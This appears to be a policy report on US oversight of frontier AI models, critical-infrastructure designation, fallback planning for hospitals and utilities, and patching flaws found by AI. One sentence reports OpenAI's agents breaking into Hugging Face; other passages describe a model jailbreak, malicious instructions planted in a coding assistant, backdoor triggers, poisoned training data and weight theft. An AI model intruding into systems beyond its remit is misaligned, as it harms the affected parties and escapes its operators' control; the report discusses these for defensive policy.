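| One body sets the threshold and another applies it | Delays when they disagree | One more agency may need to know the tests |
| Published rules and criteria for trusted partners | Almost none | Small, if partners' names stay secret |
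| Regular reports to Congress | Some staff time | More people see sensitive results |
| Independent assessors | Days or weeks for each model | More people handle unreleased models |
| Limits on how officials may use the information | Delays when another agency has a good reason to want it | None |

Publishing the rules should come first because it has few drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do, which might include running power grids or maintaining widely used software. A company that the government turned down could then check whether it met the criteria, and foreign hackers would not get a list of names.

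Congress could separate the NSA's two roles by letting CISA and NIST set the threshold and leaving the NSA to decide which models cross it. The agencies could settle most disagreements before any model arrived, so the 30-day review need not take longer.

Outside assessors would cause more delay. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes don't depend on AI companies for money, so they are well placed to resist pressure from developers. They are less well placed to resist pressure from the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be a better check on officials, though it would need more technical staff. It could review a sample of decisions afterwards, without delaying any release.

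Congress could require a report every three months on how many models the government examined, how long each test took, and whether officials asked for a delay. Most of this information could be public, with the details in a classified annex. Members now mostly have to ask for it. Budd and Khanna both wrote letters about CAISI, but officials can ignore a letter from a single member. A committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will control the committees from January.

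Limits on how the government can use test results would do the most to encourage developers to be candid. Congress could apply the rules for protected infrastructure information to these results, so that officials could use them to repair software and warn defenders but not to punish a developer in a contract dispute. It could also require the NSA to report the flaws it finds during these tests to the software's makers, unless an interagency panel agreed to a delay. The law would still need an exception for a model about to cause serious harm, but if that exception were too broad, developers would have little reason to trust the limits.

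## Applying critical-infrastructure protection to AI companies

Critical-infrastructure policy is meant to protect services whose failure would harm the country, whereas pre-release tests and blocking powers are meant to guard against dangers that a frontier model itself might pose. In the United States, this protection consists mostly of voluntary help, so AI companies that joined would get more advice than obligations. European regulators have real power over some technology suppliers, but they too use it to keep services running.

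### How the American system works

The federal government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, communications and information technology. Each sector has a sector risk management agency that leads federal work with its companies, as the Treasury does for financial services. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told a House subcommittee in April that the Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten sectors and has delegated nine of them to CISA.

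Companies exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). If hackers break into a water utility, it can send the technical details to WaterISAC, which can alert other utilities without naming the victim. The Congressional Research Service reports that some public-private partnerships of this kind drew little interest, while others seem to have helped build active communities.

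Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, and their cooperation is mostly voluntary. Any legal duties they have come from separate laws. Power companies must meet cybersecurity standards because Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards in 2005, not because energy is on the list of critical-infrastructure sectors.

Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report cyber incidents to CISA. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will also require the companies it covers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This requirement won't take effect until CISA finalises the rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October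 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10.

Companies and officials also need somewhere to discuss weaknesses in private. From 2006 they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which the Department of Homeland Security scrapped in March 2025. Companies then cancelled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cyber working group, according to Montgomery.

The replacement arrived in July 2026 as the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It keeps councils for each sector and adds cross-sector councils, regional councils, and industry councils for businesses that span several sectors. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* notes that the Department of Homeland Security exempted ANCHOR-CI from the law that opens federal advisory committees to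 the public.

Companies now have less control over the sector councils. A former CISA official writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that the old councils largely ran themselves, but CISA must now approve their members and leaders. FDD (2026), Montgomery's think tank, wants CISA to publish clear eligibility rules and let sectors nominate their own representatives. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) points to a bigger problem, the loss of liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. Without those protections, an AI company would have good reason to consult its lawyers before telling a council about a break-in.

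### What designation would bring

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the fullest case for adding AI as the seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector. It asks the president to designate the sector in a national security memorandum. AI companies would then have a lead agency and a place in the government's national risk plan. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with the companies.

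Designation also brings practical help, often free, including incident response, security software and up-to-date threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little need for free software, but the intelligence could be very useful because no company can find out by itself what a foreign spy agency is planning.

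Designation as critical infrastructure would not require a developer to get a licence, submit a model for testing or meet a security standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to have CISA develop enforceable standards with AI companies, a step that would be unnecessary if designation created them.

The group also wants designation so that AI companies have to report incidents under CIRCIA, but the largest AI developers would probably have to report anyway under CISA's 2024 proposal. It would cover most companies in the existing sectors that are too big to count as small businesses, as well as companies of any size that supply information technology to the federal government. The final rule may be narrower.

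In 2021, after Congress ordered a review of the sectors, CISA proposed four criteria for adding one:

1. Its assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating impact on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

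The criteria are only a guide. A council of senior federal officials advises the Homeland Security secretary on the list of sectors, under a charter published by CISA (2024), and the president makes the final decision.

### Whether AI is a single sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the sector as everything whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. This includes the companies that build models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

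These businesses all contribute to one product, as power stations and transmission lines do. But a chip factory and a model developer face very different risks, and the government already assigns some of these businesses to existing sectors. Data centres fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. The "primary purpose" test would also be hard to apply to a Google data centre that runs both an AI model and ordinary web searches, because part of the building might belong to a new sector and the rest to the two existing ones.

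Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to be covered as critical infrastructure one day, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. The information technology sector looks like the better fit for now, because a model that customers reach over the internet is a kind of software service and CISA already leads that sector.

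Instead of creating a new sector, the Department of Homeland Security could make AI a subsector of information technology, as it made election systems a subsector of government facilities in January 2017. This would give AI developers their own council without splitting up the data centres.

### Whether losing AI would be debilitating

The report's evidence on this point is mostly about how widely people use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Banks use AI to detect fraud, power companies to predict when equipment will need repair, and the armed forces to plan operations. This evidence doesn't show how much these organisations would struggle without AI. Losing fraud detection for a day might force a bank to check payments by hand, whereas losing a writing assistant would only slow a clerk's writing.

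The evidence about data centres is better. In October 2025 a mistake in one region of Amazon's cloud service disrupted Venmo, Delta Air Lines, AT&T and banks around the world. Montgomery told the subcommittee that the outage lasted less than a day and may have cost billions of dollars. In March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the Middle East. One of the strikes left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. But these were cloud outages, and most of the services people lost had little to do with AI models.

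CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, makes a similar distinction. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said in GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, naming data centres and communications. He described AI itself as derived from that infrastructure.

His distinction fits today's evidence, but it is a poor general rule. Water companies depend on electricity, yet water is still critical infrastructure. A model can also become unavailable while every data centre is working, as happened in June when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. That episode is weak evidence about dependence, though, because customers had had the model for only three days and few could have come to rely on it.

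Americans for Responsible Innovation's strongest argument is about corrupted models rather than outages. Only a few companies build the models that many other products use, so one corrupted model could spread the same flaw to all of them. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The attack could have done a lot of damage, although it exploited the way Amazon distributed the tool rather than a weakness in the model.

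Corruption of this kind does not fit the legal definition well, because the definition is based on the effects of a system being incapacitated or destroyed. A corrupted model still produces output, and its customers may not notice anything wrong for months. Backup suppliers would not help until someone found the problem.

The second criterion is therefore the hardest for AI to meet today, although the largest cloud providers probably meet it already. A model developer would meet it if hospitals, banks or the armed forces could not do essential work without its model and could not switch to another in time. That may become true quickly, but usage surveys cannot show whether it has, so the government would need to ask those users.

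### The precedents of space and biology

Space systems and the bioeconomy, the industries that make products using biology, have also been considered as new critical-infrastructure sectors, but President Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure added neither. CISA had proposed evaluating both. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a commission created by Congress, recommended a new sector for space systems, arguing that adversaries were already attacking them and that other sectors depended on them.

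Officials said a separate space sector made little sense because space was already part of so many other sectors, and that the risks of the bioeconomy were not unusual enough to justify one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI differs on both counts. AI has no authority comparable to the regulators that oversee space, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications. It also has risks that other industries lack, such as poisoned training data, stolen model weights and distillation.

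The reply about regulators is partly right, because state reporting laws, CAISI's tests and the White House accord mainly cover what a model might do to people. None of them makes an agency responsible for checking that a developer could keep its service running. But officials rejected a separate sector for space roughly because space systems are used throughout the other sectors. That reason applies even more strongly to AI, yet the report uses it to argue that AI deserves its own sector.

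The claim about unusual risks is weaker. Stolen weights and distillation harm the developer and may help an attacker, but the developer's customers keep their service. These risks justify guarding AI companies better, but they don't show that the country would stop functioning without them. Compromises that spread from one company to many customers are not new. In 2020 Russian hackers put malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, which sent it to thousands of organisations. Poisoned training data is the best example of a risk specific to AI, because engineers cannot find it by reading the model's code.

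A serious weakness of the existing sectors is that their plans are old. The latest public plan for communications dates from 2015. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* reports that a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in June 2026 would make CISA update all 16 sector plans within a year and revisit them every two years. The new plans would have to cover AI-enabled hacking. Adding AI suppliers to the information technology plan would close much of the gap sooner than creating a new sector, which would need its own plan.

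### Who would lead

A new sector helps only if its lead agency can do the work. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told CyberScoop that CISA is the best choice to lead it because the agency already runs several sectors and handles problems that cross between them. But CISA has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). In April, Montgomery said that 40% of positions in key areas were vacant and criticised a budget proposal that would cut the agency's funding by another $707 million.

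CISA has begun to rebuild. By September it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (per the title of Geller (2026), *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), but it was still setting up the new councils. In October it released a strategic plan with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The plan emphasizes companies' dependence on outside suppliers but mentions AI only briefly (Geller (2026), *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). CISA might therefore give a new sector little more than a name and a council.

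Hayden predicted that other agencies would compete for the job, since Commerce and the Treasury have played larger parts in AI policy under Trump. He had seen the same thing happen with space, where nothing could go ahead until every agency agreed on a leader. Commerce has a strong claim because it houses CAISI, which knows the models best. But Commerce also runs the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market, so developers might hesitate to tell it about weaknesses that it could use as grounds for another suspension.

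Much of the benefit of a new sector for AI is available without creating one. ANCHOR-CI's industry councils suit businesses that do not fit neatly into an existing sector, such as cloud providers and data-centre operators, and CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI threats but not a new sector. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, expects the government eventually to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical. But he told CyberScoop that the government should not simply add another sector and tell it to work like the rest, because the existing 16 are "all over the place".

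CISA is moving away from broad sectors. Andersen wants the agency to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm. This partly suits AI, because a few companies and large data centres matter far more than the rest. But CISA and other users told the Government Accountability Office in 2022 that an earlier list of priority assets was of little use, and a list of vital AI models would also be out of date within months. It would be more useful to list the services that depend on AI, such as a hospital's emergency department or a payment network, and record which supplier each one uses.

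The case for AI is therefore plausible on the first and third criteria, weak so far on the second, and doubtful on the fourth while CISA is short of staff. The government could add the largest developers to the information technology sector now and decide whether to create a new sector when it knows more about who depends on them.

### Regimes that impose duties

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulators identify critical technology suppliers to the financial sector individually, rather than deciding whether a whole industry is critical. Banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts and send them to their supervisors. Three EU financial authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that the financial system could not easily do without. They consider how much harm a supplier's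 failure would cause, which firms rely on it, what those firms use it for and how hard it would be to replace.

One of the authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information or blocks an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort national regulators can make financial firms stop using a supplier that does not address the risks.

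The authorities published their first list of 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but they are listed as technology suppliers to finance. The overseers may still reach other developers indirectly, because banks can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and DORA lets overseers look into a critical supplier's subcontractors.

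The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive lists cloud providers and data centres but not AI developers. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, though the directive defines cloud services in terms of shared computing resources, which does not describe a chatbot well.

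The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with physical threats such as sabotage and floods. EU countries had until July 2026 to identify the critical organisations in 11 sectors. Those organisations must then assess their risks and prepare for disruption. The directive leaves digital infrastructure mostly to NIS2, so it would add little for an AI company.

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave them a dedicated team of officials and priority help from the security agencies but, much as in the United States, did not itself impose any legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, was written to add such duties for larger data centres.

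Britain has its own version of DORA. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate companies as "critical third parties" to the financial sector, which must then test their resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. The Treasury had not designated any by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

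Australia requires operators in 11 sectors to tell the government who owns and runs their assets, according to Public Safety Canada's *Adapting to Evolving Threats*. The government can impose stricter cybersecurity duties on operators of the few systems whose failure would spread most widely.

| Regime | What it covers | Main duties | AI model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sector system | 16 sectors | Few, until CIRCIA takes effect | No AI sector; some may belong to information technology |
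| EU DORA | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Inspections and oversight of suppliers | Google and Microsoft on the 2025 list, as technology suppliers |
| EU NIS2 | Larger organisations in 18 sectors | Cyber risk management, incident reports | Not named; cloud providers are |
| UK data-centre designation | Data centres | None from designation itself | No |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Resilience tests, incident reports | No designations by January 2026 |

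Developing AI models does not bring a company under any of these regimes. Some of them cover Google, Microsoft and Amazon because those companies sell cloud services, but a specialised developer such as Anthropic is mostly outside them.

### What carries over to AI

Threat sharing would carry over to AI companies with few changes. If criminals find a way around one developer's safeguards, they will probably try it on the others, and a quick warning would let those companies prepare. But an ISAC for frontier developers would have only a handful of members, who could often guess which of them had sent an anonymous report, so they would need clear legal protection for what they shared. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure associations asked Congress in November for a ten-year renewal of the main law protecting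 such exchanges.

CIRCIA's incident-reporting rules would only partly suit AI companies, because they were written for the victims of attacks. If a thief stole a covered developer's model weights, the company would probably have to report it within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. California's law does not require a report in that case. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, CIRCIA would probably not have required a report from OpenAI, which knew most about what had gone wrong, because the victim was Hugging Face. AI therefore needs its own incident-reporting rules for harm that a model does to others.

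Supervision of key suppliers is the most useful part of the European approach for AI, because it makes regulators find out who depends on a model and for what, instead of arguing about whether AI in general is critical. The United States could build on the Bank Service Company Act, which already lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. Supervisors would have to adapt their questions for AI developers, which may retire a model or replace it with one that behaves differently, whereas a cloud provider's service stays much the same from month to month. A bank may need notice of such a change as much as it needs a plan for an outage.

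These regimes have no good way to decide whether a new product is dangerous. Infrastructure supervisors assess what would happen if a service stopped, while safety testers assess what a model could do when it is working perfectly. The jailbreak in Fable 5 would not have worried a supervisor much, because the service was available and no intruder had entered Anthropic's systems. A developer could have excellent backups and well-guarded data centres and still release a model that helps people attack the power grid.

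Infrastructure rules also barely cover models that a company uses only internally, though such a model may be the company's most capable and have the fewest safeguards. A supervisor concerned with continuity has no reason to examine it, because no outside customer would notice if it failed.

Designation could make a dangerous model harder to stop. If hospitals and power companies had relied on Fable 5 in June, CISA would have had good reason to oppose Commerce's order. Any law that designates AI companies should specify who decides when agencies disagree, and how much warning essential users get before a model is stopped.

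## Keeping essential services running when an AI model is unavailable or compromised

A hospital or water company that relies on an AI model needs a way to keep operating without it, whether or not the government classifies AI as critical infrastructure. The obvious precaution is a second model from another company, which helps less the more often the two models fail at the same time.

### How one fault reaches many services

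A hospital that uses an AI model depends on a chain of suppliers. The developer runs the model in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company and needs steady power. The hospital's requests travel there over other companies' networks. A fault at any supplier stops every service that depends on it, and some suppliers have many customers. Montgomery told the House subcommittee that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63% of the cloud market, so two AI products from unrelated companies may well run on the same cloud.

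The Amazon outage of October 2025 began with a small fault, which AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes in detail. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.) Late on October 19, two copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of an Amazon database in Virginia got in each other's way. One was running late and replaced the new addresses with old ones. The other then deleted the old ones as out of date, which left the database with no address at all. Engineers fixed this in about two and a half hours. But the system that starts new virtual servers depended on the database, and by then it had so much work waiting that it could not catch up. AWS had no established procedure for that situation, and the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours in all. The messaging app Signal stopped working, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused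 the large AWS outage?*

A month later, on November 18, the network company Cloudflare had an outage. Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare to filter out attacks and unwanted bots. A database change doubled the size of a file that the company sends to all its machines every few minutes, and the software that reads the file crashed. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and everything in just under six (Cloudflare, 2025). ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business, lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected, so a customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

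Three AI providers had service problems on the morning of September 3, 2026. Claude began returning errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and recovered by 9:16. Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Some users could not reach ChatGPT between 7:43 and 8:17, and OpenAI recorded a second period of errors later, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Duke University's IT office posted alerts about OpenAI and Claude on its status page, *AI* (2026).

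The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". In May, Anthropic had agreed to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But Grok was to keep running on a separate machine, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic said only that it had an "infrastructure issue". OpenAI blamed its own routing error for the ChatGPT outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures at the same time harm customers about as much as a shared one.

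The longest outage came from an attack. Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres set far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others. Amazon's zones within a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), which is too close to protect them from a war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a data centre in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

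TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the standard recovery plans failed because two zones were lost at once. Two months later, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Amazon told customers to move to other regions and use remote backups to restore anything they could not reach. But customers are responsible for making those backups, so a business that had relied on the zones and kept no copy elsewhere had nothing to restore from.

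### What a second supplier is worth

A model that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a second model is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each model's downtime comes from causes that stop both. Call that share β, and call the fraction of the year that one model is down u:

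joint downtime = 8,760 × [βu + ((1 − β)u)²] hours a year

The first term is the shared failures and the second is the coincidental failures. With u = 0.005 and β = 0.1, shared failures last 4.4 hours and coincidental failures about 11 minutes, or about 4.6 hours in total.

| Arrangement | Time with no working model, per year |
|---|---|
| One model | 44 hours |
| Two models, no shared causes | 13 minutes |
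| Two models, 5% of downtime shared | 2.4 hours |
| Two models, 10% shared | 4.6 hours |
| Three models, 10% shared by all three | 4.4 hours |

Adding a third supplier reduces downtime by only about ten minutes a year if it shares the other two suppliers' causes of failure, whereas halving those shared causes reduces it by more than two hours. An operator should therefore look for a second supplier on a different cloud and network before it pays for a third.

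The 10% is an illustration, but the September outages suggest that the true figure is not zero. Suppose each provider has 20 outages a year of about two hours each, or roughly 99.5% availability. If outages came at random, those of any given pair of providers would overlap about once in five years, and those of all three less than once in 600 years. Outages are not quite random, however, because engineers make more changes and customers send more requests during working hours, and a second cloud contract does not remove that shared cause.

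Customers can also spread a failure when one model goes down, because many of them switch to its competitors, which may not have room for them. Cloudflare had a smaller version of this problem after the main fault was fixed, when people rushed to log in and slowed its control panel down again. An operator whose backup plan depends on another provider's spare capacity should ask whether that capacity is reserved.

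The formula leaves out the time it takes to switch. If two of the 20 outages are shared and switching takes 15 minutes, the other 18 add four and a half hours of downtime a year, about as much as the shared failures. The formula is also a poor guide to rare, long outages. The government's 18-day suspension of Fable 5 lasted about as long as ten years of ordinary downtime at 99.5%. Operators need separate plans for outages that last a few hours and those that last a month.

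### Errors that nobody notices

A backup takes over only if a person or program detects that the main system has failed. Failure is harder to detect when the system keeps running but gives wrong answers than when it stops. Both of the 2025 outages included examples of wrong answers. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. At Cloudflare, customers on the newer version of its software saw error pages, while those on the older version saw no errors. But the older version scored every visitor as a likely bot, so websites that block bots would have turned away real people.

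A similar failure occurs when a language model misstates a patient's dose in a summary. One defence is to give the same case to a second model and have a person review the case whenever the two disagree. This works only if different models make different mistakes, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, looking at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. One leaderboard had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did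 models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. They note that Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in separate work in 2025.

If two models were each wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 10 cases. They would give the same wrong answer in about 3 of those if they matched only by chance, or 6 at the 60% rate. If half of one model's mistakes fell on cases that the other also got wrong, both would be wrong in 50 cases. At the 60% rate, they would give the same wrong answer in 30 of those, and a cross-check that flags only disagreements would miss all 30.

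Kim and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. They then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is error.

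The 60% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. People and models alike choose some wrong answers more often than others. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two good models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing an error. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. But the third experiment, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, used human ratings instead of an answer key, and more accurate models shared more errors there too.

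So a second model protects better against an outage than against a mistake. An operator can guard against mistakes better with a different kind of check, such as the dose limits in a pharmacy's software, a reading from a physical gauge, or a person who has not seen the model's answer.

### Stolen and tampered models

Stealing a copy of a model's weights does not interrupt the service, but it may still endanger customers. The thief can try millions of inputs on the copy without the developer seeing any of them. If a hospital uses the same model, an input that makes the copy misread a medical record or reveal confidential instructions will probably work on the hospital's version too. The hospital therefore has reason to want to know about the theft even if its own service never stops.

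Public estimates of how well developers guard their models' weights are getting old. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states. RAND expected that reaching the highest level would take years and need government help. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, mainly to stop attackers who did not work for a state. Developers' security may have improved since then, but attackers' tools have improved too.

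Tampering is worse for customers than an outage because it changes the answers they get. An attacker might alter the training data, the weights, or the software and instructions around the model.

An operator can catch some tampering by testing the model every day, and after every update, on a fixed set of cases with known answers. If the score drops, something has changed. The test will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because the test cases are unlikely to include that trigger. An operator that downloads an open-weight model can also compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match proves that nobody has altered the file since then, but the model may already have been corrupted when the developer published it.

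Recovering from a compromised model is harder than recovering from an outage. Restoring an earlier version helps only if it predates the tampering, and if someone poisoned the training data, every version trained on it is suspect. The safest course is to switch to an unrelated model or to manual work while the developer investigates. That means giving up a system that still seems to work, so an operator should decide in advance who can order the switch and how much evidence that person needs.

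### What a hospital or utility can do

An operator first needs a list of every task that uses AI, which model does the task, where that model runs, and how long the task can wait. The list has to include suppliers' suppliers, though even a supplier can be unaware of a dependency. In the October outage, customers of Amazon's Redshift database service could not log in with certain accounts in any region of the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service depend on a system in Virginia. A hospital could voluntarily keep the kind of register that EU banks must keep.

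Each urgent task needs a manual fallback. A hospital can write its discharge summaries a day late, but if it uses a model to spot patients at risk of sepsis, nurses have to be able to go back within minutes to checking vital signs on a schedule. A power company can do without predictions of equipment failure for a week, but if a model helps to run the network, the control room has to be able to take over at once.

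Manual fallbacks tend to decay. Staff who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it, and managers may have cut staff because the model was doing the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of lost skill at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Within months of the doctors starting to use it, the share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and the AI was not a language model. Regular shifts without the model would keep people in practice, but would use up some of the time the model saves.

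For tasks that staff can't take over again themselves, the operator needs a second model and should test it on cases the operator has already handled, because public benchmark scores don't show how well a model handles a particular hospital's notes. Two equally good models can still behave differently. The substitute may refuse different requests, format its answers in a way that other software can't read, or respond badly to instructions that staff wrote for the first model. Suppose the usual model flags 50 of 1,000 patients for review and the substitute flags 120, but the nurses have time for 60. The substitute might catch more of the sick patients and still fail in practice, because the nurses couldn't review everyone it flags. Developers keep updating their models, so old test results may be a poor guide to the current version.

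The backup should already be running when the operator needs it. During the October outage, Amazon's existing virtual servers kept running but customers could not start new ones, so a plan to launch a backup in an emergency would have failed. Operators can avoid this by sending a small share of everyday work to the second model, which also tests it continually. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would also keep working during a network failure, although the hospital would have to pay for the equipment and find people to maintain it.

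Rehearsals reveal gaps in the plan. After the Cloudflare failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether anyone had undone the temporary fixes. If a hospital lost its AI model, doctors could start pasting patients' records into their own chatbot accounts. A good drill would include the switch back to the model, when the delayed work arrives all at once. In some drills, the model should give wrong answers instead of stopping, to measure how long staff take to notice.

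Finally, the operator can ask for notice in its contract. Developers routinely retire old models, so a hospital might ask for six months' warning and access to the old version while it tests the new one. It might also ask to be told promptly of any theft or tampering. A small hospital has little bargaining power, but a group of hospitals buying together might get these terms. No contract could have given customers notice in June, because Anthropic itself had no notice before the government's letter arrived. The only protection against that kind of loss is a fallback that the same order does not cover, such as a model already on the hospital's own machines or staff who can still do the work themselves.

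## Giving defenders early access to repair software

Even a hospital with a good fallback plan would rather keep intruders out. A model that finds software flaws can help with this if the people who repair software get it before attackers have anything similar. Government visibility before release can therefore help protect infrastructure, because officials who learn early that a model is good at hacking can use the time to help get software fixed.

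### From one flaw to one water company

wolfSSL is a free package of code that billions of devices use to make secure connections. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an attack that would let someone forge certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. Visitors to a fake bank website would have seen nothing wrong.

Suppose a small water company's pump controllers contain wolfSSL. The first four steps below follow the process in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the last two would have to happen before the company was any safer.

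1. The model finds the flaw and may build a working attack, which is good evidence that the flaw is real.
2. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses how serious it is and checks whether anyone has already fixed it.
3. The reviewers report it to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers finish early.
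4. The maintainers write and release a patch. In May 2026 this took two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found.
5. The manufacturer of the pump controllers puts the corrected code into an update for its own product.
6. The water company hears about the update, tests it and installs it, perhaps on a night when it can turn the pumps off.

The maintainers of wolfSSL have released their patch, but Anthropic (2026) warns on its public dashboard that users may not have installed the patches counted there. The dashboard also lists a serious flaw in open62541, a library for communication between industrial machines. A better model speeds up finding flaws and makes patching them easier, but installing a patch at a water company, for example, depends mostly on whether someone there has the time.

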